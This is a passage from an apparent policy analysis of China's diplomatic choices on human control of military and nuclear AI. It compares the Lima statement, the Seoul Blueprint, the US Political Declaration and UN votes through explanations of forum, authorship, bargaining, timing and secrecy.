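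India's explanation is the closest available parallel to China's behaviour. India also abstained and had also stayed out of the Seoul Blueprint. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The delegate then argued that AI in nuclear command systems was a complex subject on which states lacked common concepts, that AI could improve those systems, and that a whole technology should not be stigmatised.

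India makes a promise about the final decision but refuses to promise anything about the surrounding systems, and a government can take this position in any forum.

Some of the resistance seems to have been about the Assembly's role. The First Committee voted separately on the paragraph that puts the subject on the next year's agenda, approving it by 101 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. It approved the whole draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. A state that disliked only the wording could have abstained on the draft and still voted to discuss the subject again, but few seem to have done so. This does not prove that the states opposing or abstaining objected to the forum, because delegations often vote the same way on every part of a resolution.

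Other governments had reservations unrelated to owning nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and what human control means for nuclear weapons. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which had rejected it anyway.

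China may have abstained because it was reluctant to vote against a text that approvingly cited its own promise, although the same citation did not stop the United States from voting no. China may also have wanted to avoid offending the many developing countries that voted in favour. Either way, the UN setting may have softened China's response without winning its support.

### Russia's opposition and China's distance from it

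According to Sullivan, the Lima statement separated China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. If he is right, China's choice of forum was partly a choice about whether to differ from Russia in public.

A year after Lima, Russia's delegate explained his country's vote on resolution 80/23 to the First Committee. He said that separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that the issue should be discussed mainly by the states with nuclear weapons. He also called the initiative premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, and argued that any commitment made without shared definitions would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

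This fits Sullivan's description, although it cannot confirm what Russia did in multilateral bodies before Lima. The Lima statement also fits only one of the two parts of the Russian argument. Two nuclear powers agreed on it between themselves, which is roughly the setting Russia recommended, but they left human control undefined, which was Russia's complaint about Mexico's draft.

The voting record suggests that Russia's opposition did not decide China's position. China endorsed the Call to Action and made the Lima promise without Russia, and it voted differently from Russia on all four of the 2025 texts in the table above. The United States voted with Russia on those texts. China and Russia both voted against the Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, so China sides with Russia on some nuclear questions, but evidently not all.

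Concern for Russia also does little to explain why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul Blueprint. Endorsing the Blueprint could have been awkward for China because the organisers had not invited its partner Russia to Seoul. But China broke with Moscow much more conspicuously when it made a joint promise with the American president. Concern for Russia may have slowed the negotiations that led to Lima, as Sullivan implies, without determining how they ended.

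### The declaration of Trump, Xi and Putin

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Vladimir Putin joined them that day for what the journalist Ozimek describes as the first meeting of all three leaders. They issued a joint declaration, and the versions their governments published differ mainly in the order of the names. The declaration is therefore firmer evidence of what they agreed than separate readouts would be.

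The leaders stated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan used in 1984 and repeated with the Soviet Union in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration also covers reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum, and immunity for state officials from international courts. None of the points Ozimek describes concerns AI.

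Any of the three governments could have kept AI out of their joint declaration, so its omission does not show that China refused to extend the Lima statement to Russia. Russia had called commitments on the subject premature a year earlier, and the United States had voted against the Assembly's text. It may also be that nobody proposed an AI clause, or that Trump and Xi preferred to keep the subject in their own dialogue. By the Chinese account, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that humans must always control AI, so he was evidently willing to discuss it with at least one of the other two leaders.

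The declaration's omission of human control also does not cancel the Lima statement. Governments do not usually repeat every earlier promise in a new text, and the declaration's general sentence about nuclear war is compatible with the Lima statement's specific one about who decides to use nuclear weapons.

The promised dialogue may provide better evidence than the declaration of whether the forum affects what China will accept. Ozimek notes that China had resisted discussing denuclearisation with Washington and Moscow for years, so its agreement to any three-way talks on nuclear risks is a change. The talks would also nearly meet Russia's condition that the nuclear powers discuss AI among themselves. If China accepted wording there about warning and command systems that it would not support in the General Assembly, the forum would have made a difference. If it again agreed only that a human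 must make the final decision, the content of the promise would be the better explanation.

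## Whether authorship matters: who proposes, who drafts and who takes the credit

The United States wrote the Political Declaration, which China did not endorse. But the United States also proposed the promise that China accepted in Lima, so a proposal's American origin was not enough on its own to make China reject it.

Authorship can be split between governments. One may propose a text, another may write the drafts and decide which changes go in, and a third may get the public credit, so that newspapers and other governments treat the text as that government's own. The United States had all three roles for the Political Declaration. It consulted other governments and dropped the nuclear clause as a result, but in the end they could only add their names to an American document.

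The United States proposed the language agreed in Lima, but the two governments negotiated the wording for about a year and both presidents got the credit. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) describes human control as something both countries believe in. Neither government's account identifies the sentence as an American idea, so a Chinese official who had to defend it at home could present it as China's own position.

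| Text | Proposer | Who held the pen | Public credit | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Summit hosts | Probably the hosts | The hosts | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States | United States | United States | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | United States | United States | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution on access to AI, July 2024 | China | China, in negotiation with others | China | Sponsored |
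| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | South Korea and co-hosts | South Korea and co-hosts | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States | Both governments | Both presidents | Affirmed |

China supported one text that the United States drafted and declined another that the United States did not draft, so a simple rule against American texts explains neither decision.

### Reactive devaluation

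People tend to think less of the same proposal when it comes from an adversary. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. In *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, Ross (1995) describes experiments he ran with Constance Stillinger and other colleagues towards the end of the Cold War. In one, Americans judged a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They all read the same plan, but each was told it came from either Ronald Reagan, a group of neutral analysts or the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

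When the plan was attributed to Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent when it was attributed to neutral analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Most of the gap between Reagan and Gorbachev therefore came from naming an adversary, since replacing Reagan with the analysts lowered the figure by only ten percentage points.

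A second experiment took place at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa. The students compared two compromise plans, and hearing that the university was about to adopt one tended to make them rate it as a smaller concession.

The Israeli–Palestinian conflict provided a harder test because the peace plans were real and the participants had to live with the conflict. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies. In the first, Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli plan when they were told it was Palestinian. In the second, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they were told it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks", who favoured a harder line, also thought a proposal was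 relatively bad for their own people when they were told it came from Israel's dovish government. "Doves" did not, so distrust of the author can evidently matter even when the author is one's own government.

The third study examined how people interpret a proposal's terms. A reader may take "security", for example, to mean one thing in a friend's plan and another in an enemy's. This can be reasonable, because an adversary has probably looked after its own interests. Its support for a text is therefore some evidence about what the text will do, especially when the terms are vague.

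### From survey respondents to a foreign ministry

Lawfare offered the proposal's authorship as one of several possible explanations for China's reluctance before the 2023 Woodside summit. China might have agreed with keeping autonomy out of nuclear command but still responded coolly, partly because the proposal was American.

The experiments don't transfer directly to a foreign ministry. A survey respondent spends a few minutes on a plan and has no responsibility for the outcome. A ministry can spend months on a text, consult specialists and ask the other side what a word means, all of which might correct a first impression. But *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were about as susceptible as individuals to several biases, including reactive devaluation. Discussion inside a ministry may therefore correct the bias less than one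 would hope.

There is little reason to think that people in China are immune either. In parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, researchers at the University of Hong Kong found evidence in both publics of the biases behind the security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for threats. They also found that asking people to take the other side's perspective can backfire when they feel threatened. But the participants were members of the public, and the study did not measure how they reacted to an adversary's proposals.

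The diplomatic record contains two rough equivalents of the original experiment. In the first, different sponsors proposed similar wording. The nuclear clause appeared in the American Declaration in February 2023 and, with nearly the same wording, in the Seoul Blueprint nineteen months later. Participants in Ross's study rated a proposal almost as favourably when it was attributed to neutral analysts as when it was attributed to Reagan, so China might have been expected to respond more warmly to a group led by South Korea than to Washington. China endorsed neither document. This is some evidence against reactive devaluation, but Chinese diplomats knew where the wording came from, and Britain, one of the co-hosts, had made the original pledge with the United States and France, so they may have regarded the clause as American whoever presented it.

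The United States sought a nuclear commitment from China before the Woodside summit and got one in Lima a year later, so its role as proposer cannot explain why China's answer changed. It also offered no new concession in its own nuclear policy. GZERO Media (2024) reports that the Biden administration had issued a memorandum in October 2024 prohibiting the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The United States was still asking China to match a promise the United States had already made, which was one of Lawfare's reasons for expecting China to be reluctant.

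Reactive devaluation could still have played a part. A year of negotiation may have made the proposal feel less American to the Chinese officials who worked on it. But the promise had also become narrower, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### The right to write the rules

A government can think a rival's text is sensible and still refuse to join it, because joining would concede the rival's right to write the rules. Tong Zhao, a scholar of Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gave roughly this explanation to Breaking Defense in November 2023. He said Chinese diplomacy was still focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing" American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI.

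China had some grounds for seeing the Political Declaration this way, since the declaration's measures largely followed existing Pentagon practice. According to Breaking Defense, the State Department presented it a week after the Pentagon overhauled its policy on autonomous systems. By endorsing the declaration, China would have accepted its main military rival's policy as the international starting point.

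Chinese officials have since made the objection in general terms. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms and must not become an excuse for sanctioning other countries. The passage covers outer space and cyberspace as well as AI, and it does not mention the Political Declaration or REAIM. Still, it suggests a fear that a group of states could write a non-binding code of conduct and later punish others for falling short of it.

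Chinese commentators accuse Washington of the same possessiveness. Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily, quoted by Geopolitechs, wrote that the United States is highly sensitive about who makes the rules. He said it does not want to shape standards with countries like China and prefers "small-circle" rules among its allies. Jin does not speak for the government.

If China's objection is reactive devaluation, meaning that it simply distrusts American proposals, a neutral author should help. If the dispute is over who writes the rules, a neutral author will help very little, but including China in the drafting will help a lot. China's choices in 2024 fit the second explanation better, since it did not endorse the Korean-led Blueprint but accepted the Lima wording, which it had negotiated itself.

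Authorship does not easily explain why China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, since the published accounts do not credit China with any of the drafting. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the summit that produced it, also wrote the 2025 UN resolution on military AI that China apparently voted for. China does not seem to mind their authorship when a text calls for little more than further discussion.

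Zhao gave a different explanation after the Seoul summit. According to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he said China was taking part in discussions but was very cautious about specific commitments that "might tie its hands in the future". That caution would apply no matter who had written the Blueprint.

### What China has written itself

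China had its own text on military AI fourteen months before the United States presented the Political Declaration. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) states that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries must try to ensure people can suspend them at any time. It also calls for operator training, compliance with humanitarian law, and human responsibility for what the systems do. It says countries should regulate systems according to risk and avoid using technologies too early if they could have serious consequences.

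China submitted the paper to a review conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. China later cited it in a working paper on autonomous weapons (China, 2022) and listed it among its contributions in another submission (China, 2025).

Xi announced a broader text in October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China (2023) circulated it at the UN a few days later. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) mostly concerns civilian AI. In its one sentence on military AI, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. Elsewhere it asks those who research and develop AI to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to the Chinese account, Xi used the same formula with Trump in Shenzhen three years later, so on that occasion he was repeating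 a Chinese text.

The 2025 white paper likewise says that humans should take ultimate responsibility, that relevant weapon systems should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", and that people rather than weapons should decide the outcome of a war.

| Text | What it asks for | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | Human control, and efforts to allow suspension at any time | "Relevant" weapon systems |
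| Chinese initiative, 2023 | AI always under human control | AI in general |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Human control and ultimate human responsibility | "All relevant" weapon systems |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Appropriate care, senior oversight, and safeguards such as a way to switch systems off | Military AI, with senior oversight for high-consequence systems |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Appropriate measures on human judgement and control | The use of force |
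| Seoul Blueprint, nuclear clause | Human control and involvement | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |

On conventional weapons, China's wording is stricter than the Political Declaration's, because the Chinese position paper requires human control of a weapon as such and none of the Declaration's ten measures does. The two documents overlap on training, legal compliance and the ability to stop a system. It is therefore unlikely that China declined the Declaration because the text asked for too much human control.

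The strict wording may cover few weapons, however. China has not said in these texts which systems are "relevant". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China has consistently told the Geneva expert group that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with humanitarian law. But Breaking Defense reports that China counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can stop it once it is running, so a weapon with an off switch would not count. China can support a ban on autonomous weapons in these terms while building most of the systems that other governments worry about. A government that drafts a text can choose definitions like this one, which is a practical reason to want to draft it.

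The position paper and the 2023 initiative do not mention nuclear weapons. Neither does the white paper's section on military AI, although the ministry published it a year after Lima, where China affirmed the American-proposed promise of human control. The omission may only reflect how the ministry divides up its subjects. It could also mean that China does not consider the promise part of its own programme for military AI.

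China's programme seems to have influenced the Lima text. In 2021 the ministry asked countries to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", and the White House readout uses the same phrase in the sentence after the nuclear promise. Neither government has said who suggested it, but China probably did, because it had used the phrase before. If so, the AI paragraph combined an American promise about nuclear weapons with Chinese wording on military AI.

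The phrase also complicates another of Zhao's comments to Breaking Defense, that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged and unclear. China had already been using the word for two years, so perhaps it objects less to the word than to letting the United States decide what counts as responsible. This would fit the third study by Maoz and colleagues, in which how people interpreted a proposal's terms partly affected how they valued it, but outside observers couldn't distinguish that effect from a deliberate refusal to accept American definitions.

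### Two UN resolutions and an exchange of support

In 2024 China and the United States each supported a UN resolution on civilian AI that the other had written. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted the American resolution, which supported efforts to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" and had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Fortune (2024). On 1 July, with American support, the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, which urged wealthy countries to help poorer ones gain equal opportunities to use AI.

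BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that China became a co-sponsor of the American resolution "at the last minute", and described the two countries as "jockeying to write the rules" for AI. China still backed a text known to be American, which is hard to explain if American authorship is enough to rule out China's support.

Each side shared in the credit for the other's resolution. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and China's as focused on building countries' capacity. He thanked the United States for its positive role. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the American mission, said negotiators had shaped the Chinese resolution to "further the vision and approach" that the United States had set out in March. The Chinese text had more than 140 sponsors, according to LatestLY, which carried both men's remarks.

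This suggests that reciprocity can make authorship matter less, because a government that joins a rival's text looks less like a follower if the rival then joins one of its own. The White House readout from Lima supports this reading. It describes the presidents' AI commitments as "building on" the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions and the dialogue between their officials.

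No public account describes an agreed exchange, though. China co-sponsored the American text more than three months before the Assembly adopted the Chinese one, so it had no guarantee of American support in return. It may have expected that support later, or may just have wanted to avoid standing apart from more than a hundred other states. Both resolutions were easy to support because neither covered military AI.

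There is no public sign that Washington offered a comparable exchange for the Political Declaration, such as supporting China's 2021 position paper or another Chinese text on military AI in return for an endorsement. In Seoul, China had no document of its own for the hosts to endorse in return for its endorsement of the Blueprint.

### Experts who write in pairs

Unofficial experts have also tried to avoid the problem by having each side write its own text and publishing the two together. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has produced several such pairs. Its participants do not represent their governments, so they can discuss ideas that officials could not yet propose.

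One of their projects was a pair of glossaries of AI terms. According to Brookings, the American experts compiled one and the Chinese experts the other, so that each team could see exactly what the other meant by a term. Neither side had to accept the other's definitions.

A later pair of essays, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, went further, because one author took up the other's idea. In her half, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed a hierarchy of risks. Xiao, who wrote the Chinese half, credited Sisson by name and called the hierarchy a constructive starting point, then argued for red lines that both countries would recognise. The proposal's American origin did not stop Xiao from valuing it, at least in a setting where she was also free to add her own.

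Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) uses the same arrangement, with an American perspective by Sisson and a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Their rules against autonomous cyberattacks on nuclear command systems are nearly the same, but each government could adopt its own expert's version without appearing to copy the other.

Jiang's proposed hotline for AI incidents is more ambitious. The Straits Times describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military crisis line, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls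 about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Shared authorship would not solve this problem, since by her account Chinese officers cannot respond until their leaders have settled on a position, which may take days.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork for the Lima statement to five years of discussions in the dialogue. If that is right, the statement was less purely American in origin than the accounts of Biden's officials imply, and Chinese experts may have helped shape the idea before the White House put it to Beijing. But Brookings runs the dialogue and has an interest in its success. Chris McGuire recalls that the promise grew out of internal American policy debates in 2021, and he does not mention the dialogue. The two accounts could both be true if the American policy came from those debates and the dialogue explains why Chinese officials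 were eventually willing to discuss it.

Paired drafting becomes harder when the two sides need a single text, such as the shared definition of "meaningful human control" that Jiang wants. Two glossaries can show that the definitions differ, but officials from both countries would have to agree on the wording of a shared definition, and on whether a weapon with an off switch counts as autonomous.

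## Explanations from interest, bargaining and timing

China may have made its choices for reasons of interest, bargaining or timing that have little to do with who wrote a text or where governments agreed on it. A government might reject a commitment that would restrict weapons it is building, or hold the commitment back for a better offer. It might also decline because diplomatic relations are poor at the time. A government that keeps its nuclear command secret may prefer to say as little about it as possible.

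The simplest of these explanations is that China gave up less in Lima than it would have by endorsing the Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint. In Lima, it agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and it had no known plan to do otherwise. The other two documents cover drones, targeting software and command systems, all of which China is building.

### What the Chinese armed forces are building

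The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentisation", meaning a shift from forces that depend on information networks to forces that depend on AI and automation. Yuan (2026) writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that faster progress towards this is one of the PLA's benchmarks for its centenary in 2027 and a pillar of its planned modernisation for 2035. Chinese analysts write of "overtaking on a curve", which means using a change in technology to pass a rival that is ahead. Yuan thinks China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is narrowing the gap quickly.

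The PLA's current work includes software that helps commanders make decisions, tools for choosing targets at sea, in the air and in space, and programs that combine intelligence from many sources. Saalman (2026) used contracts and technical reports to trace some of this work in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2020, PLA units and state aerospace institutes ordered communications systems, control software and collision-avoidance sensors for drone swarms. In May 2022, a Chinese satellite used AI to track an American aircraft carrier, the USS Harry S. Truman. One PLA supplier created an AI wargaming simulator called AlphaWar, and the PLA uses the Chinese language model DeepSeek for non-combat support.

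Saalman's evidence is weaker for nuclear weapons. Many of her entries describe what AI could add to a missile or bomber, and she notes that open sources do not always show what it does in these weapons. For example, pattern recognition would help the DF-26 missile hit a moving ship, but this does not show that the missile has it.

### AI in nuclear early warning

Chinese research on early warning is more revealing because the Seoul Blueprint's nuclear clause, unlike the Lima statement, covers actions that inform a nuclear decision.

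*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes PLA-affiliated researchers who use machine learning to combine data from several kinds of sensor into one judgment on whether a ballistic missile is coming. In one study, researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang aimed to make detection faster and more automatic. American practice is to require confirmation from two different sources, usually infrared satellites and radar, before retaliating. A single combined judgment can make it hard to tell whether the satellites and radar agreed.

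Speed matters more to China than it used to. The US Defense Department assessed in December 2025 that China has radars and satellites that would let it detect incoming missiles and launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. Chinese engineers also seem to worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the engineers were mainly looking for ways to avoid missed detections, unlike American military analysts. Richter and Tom infer that the PLA would rather reduce false alarms with better technology than with rules that slow its response, but they concede that China's secrecy makes it hard to be confident about this.

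Some Chinese scholars think AI in reconnaissance and early-warning systems could make nuclear war less likely. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other. In Saalman's translation, they wrote that "AI-induced strategic instability is not completely unsolvable". Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce the risk of misjudgement.

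This optimism does not extend to letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. In 2021, an expert writing in the PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom also think China is unlikely to maintain such a system. When Xi affirmed human control in Lima in 2024, he was accepting a limit that the PLA Daily article had already defended. But the Seoul clause would have applied to early warning, where Chinese researchers were adding automation.

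### Whether the broader texts would have cost China anything

The declarations are not binding and prohibit very little, which makes it difficult to explain China's decision by the limits they would have placed on its armed forces. The Seoul clause on human control of nuclear weapons would not have kept AI out of early-warning systems, and neither does the similar American pledge of 2022. The United States, Britain, France and South Korea all endorsed the Blueprint while developing AI for their armed forces. It is hard to see why the text would have restricted China much more than it restricted them.

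China's own record also counts against the explanation. China was buying parts for drone swarms in 2020, yet in 2023 it endorsed the Call to Action, which covers all military AI. Saalman, however, writes that China endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint. She is probably mistaken about the Call to Action, because several news reports from The Hague at the time listed China as a supporter. If she is right, China has stayed out of every general text on military AI from these summits, and one of the main counterexamples to the explanation no longer holds.

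Chinese officials might still have seen a disadvantage in endorsing the texts if they were considering what limits on military AI could follow. A country that is catching up cannot be sure which systems it will need in ten years, so it has reason to keep its options open. Tong Zhao gave roughly this explanation after Seoul, and Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily later gave a similar one. It makes China's caution understandable, but many other countries with developing military AI programmes judged the risk acceptable.

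China may also have seen little benefit in endorsing the declarations. Yuan, drawing on an article by the Chinese scholars Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, describes a fear that the United States could use AI to find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, then destroy them with long-range precision strikes, leaving China less able to retaliate. None of the declarations would have stopped the United States from using AI in this way. The Lima statement didn't either, but it committed China to less.

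The Lima promise was easy to make because it barely constrained China's programmes. This explains less well why China declined the Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint, which would have constrained those programmes only slightly more.

### A promise worth saving for Washington

By the time of the Seoul summit, the United States had been asking China for about a year to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and had been open about how much it wanted this. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department called such a declaration "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to Asia Financial. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it could ask for something in return.

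The dates fit this explanation. In a White House (2024) briefing, a senior official said the administration had been working towards the Lima meeting since Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, about two weeks before the Seoul summit. If China had endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul, it would have had less to offer in Lima because it would only have been repeating an earlier promise, as the United States was.

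*Can China and the US Find Common Ground*, published in The Diplomat in July 2024, suggested that American restrictions on AI chips might have led Beijing to hold out for concessions. It also described a possible trade in which the United States would promise full human control over its nuclear targeting and China would accept human involvement in the final decision. China's side of that trade is close to what China affirmed in Lima. The article was conjecture, however, and no public source reports that either government proposed the trade.

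Saalman reports that at the Geneva talks in May 2024, China sought relief from American limits on advanced technology and proposed joint research on AI, while the Americans wanted to discuss how to manage competition. The talks were poorly suited to a bargain of that size. Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, notes that the officials were mid-level and that the meeting was not meant to produce substantive results. ThePrint reported that the talks were not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

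There is no public evidence that China received anything in return for the Lima statement. Xi complained about export controls at the same meeting, saying that "small yard, high fences" was "not what a major country should pursue", according to Connecticut Public (2024). The phrase refers to the American policy of tightly guarding a small set of technologies. Sullivan told reporters that Biden had defended the policy again that day and that his team would urge the next administration to continue it, according to the White House transcript. He announced no concession on Taiwan either.

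The United States could have made a private concession that neither government would necessarily disclose. China may also have wanted a calm final meeting with Biden or recognition as the other leading power in AI. Its only visible gain is that the United States settled for a sentence much narrower than its own pledge. If China agreed in exchange for that narrower wording, it was bargaining over what it would have to promise rather than over chips or Taiwan.

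The bargaining explanation also fits later events poorly. Once the presidents had affirmed the sentence in Lima, China no longer had a reason to hold it back for bargaining. Yet China's white paper of November 2025 returned to human control of "relevant weapon systems" without mentioning nuclear weapons, and China abstained on resolution 80/23 the following week. The explanation also doesn't work for the final Political Declaration or the A Coruña text, because neither had a nuclear clause for China to hold back. Bargaining therefore explains, at most, China's decision in Seoul.

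### Relations between Woodside and Lima

China's answers might instead have followed changes in its relations with the United States. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. Kulacki (2024) says in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* that the Americans hoped to learn more about China's nuclear forces, while the Chinese wanted a sign that Washington might give up "strategic competition". Neither side got what it wanted, and they issued no joint statement.

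Few experts expected much on AI that autumn. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), Tong Zhao said the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. A month after Woodside, Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University said in Lau's *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* that she was not optimistic because the two countries were "still too divided". She thought the United States had an incentive to limit China's technology, and China wanted to escape its technological dependence.

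In January 2024 a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US*. That March, nuclear specialists from both countries met unofficially in Shanghai. The Chinese group, led by a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, assured the Americans that it would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan. One long-standing Chinese participant later told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and believed the two countries had missed their chance to prevent an arms race. Other Chinese participants were less pessimistic.

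American arms sales to Taiwan then gave China, which claims the island as its territory, a reason to break off the official talks. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists several packages that Washington announced after the November meeting, including $300 million of spare and repair parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, both in June 2024. Congress had also approved $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April.

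On 17 July, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it would "hold off discussion" of a new round of arms control consultations. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) quotes the ministry as saying that US arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere". The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, said China remained willing to talk if the United States respected its "core interests". His American counterpart, Matthew Miller, replied that linking the talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability".

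Kulacki thinks Taiwan was only part of the reason. He also points to tariffs, technology restrictions and American military activity near China, and considers it highly likely that the gloomy reports from Shanghai influenced the decision. On this account, Beijing had concluded eight weeks before the Seoul summit that nuclear talks with Washington were not worth having, so endorsing a nuclear clause that the United States supported would have been an odd next step.

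But poor relations did not prevent the Lima statement. ThePrint reported at the time that nuclear talks had stalled and that nobody expected formal negotiations soon, although semi-official exchanges had resumed. China had refused the nuclear promise in November 2023, just after official arms control talks, and made it in November 2024, when those talks were apparently still suspended. If the state of nuclear diplomacy had decided the matter, one would expect China to have agreed in 2023 and refused in 2024.

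### What changed in 67 days

The Lima statement came 67 days after the Seoul Blueprint, and Chinese nuclear doctrine is unlikely to have changed in that time. China's published policy of not using nuclear weapons first was the same before and after, and its 2025 white papers repeated it. Chinese leaders presumably believed in September, as they did in November, that a human should decide whether to launch.

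Several conditions that might have influenced Beijing were also similar on both dates. The export controls were in force throughout. Military contacts had resumed before the Seoul summit, and in Lima Biden asked Xi to continue them through the change of administration. Biden had withdrawn from the presidential race in July, so Chinese officials knew before Seoul that he would leave office in January.

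Biden's successor was not known until Donald Trump won the election, eleven days before the Lima meeting. Xi may have wanted to record some agreement with Biden while he could, or he may have thought a promise to a departing president carried little risk. Both explanations are guesses. According to Sullivan's account in Mint, the negotiation lasted more than a year, so the election result did not start it, though it could have affected Xi's final decision.

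The meeting between the two presidents probably mattered more. Such meetings give officials a deadline and a result to announce. The Seoul summit set no such deadline for the talks between Washington and Beijing, and the wording on human control may not have been ready by then.

Chinese officials may also have needed approval from senior leaders. Authority over China's nuclear weapons rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The head of the delegation in Seoul was a deputy director in a foreign ministry department and could hardly have accepted language about nuclear command on his own. Carla Freeman said of the crisis line in The Straits Times that Chinese officials wait for their leaders to settle on a position, and the same may be true at summits. No source says that this is why China did not endorse the Blueprint in Seoul.

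The timing explanation covers only autumn 2024. Timing may have affected when China accepted the nuclear human-control language, but it does not explain why China also did not endorse the Political Declaration in 2023 or the A Coruña text in 2026, when circumstances were quite different.

### Secrecy about nuclear command

China publishes very little about how it would order a nuclear strike. Saalman writes that China's official documents have historically offered guiding principles rather than operational details. The November 2025 white paper was more specific than its predecessors, mentioning capabilities in early warning, command and control, and rapid response. But most of what outsiders know still comes from secondary sources, and even the basic chain of command is partly inferred. A 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, concluded that launch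 orders "would most likely flow" from the Central Military Commission directly to the missile units.

The secrecy has a military purpose. China has long relied on a fairly small nuclear force that must survive an attack to retaliate, and hiding that force makes it harder to destroy. Chen and Zhu suggested that countries worried about AI reconnaissance could attack an opponent's sensors, feed its algorithms misleading data or use "strategic deception" to protect their forces. A government planning to use such methods would not want to discuss which sensors and communications links its own forces depend on.

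Secrecy distinguishes between the texts better than the burden of compliance does. The Lima statement raises only the question of whether a human makes the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China can answer yes without revealing anything. A promise about every action that informs or executes that decision invites questions about which sensors use AI, whether officers see the original data, and who can reject a warning. The Political Declaration calls on endorsers to release information about how they apply it, and resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed states to publish policies on their command systems. The A Coruña text suggests sharing information on national policies and exploring visits to facilities. China declined to support any of these three.

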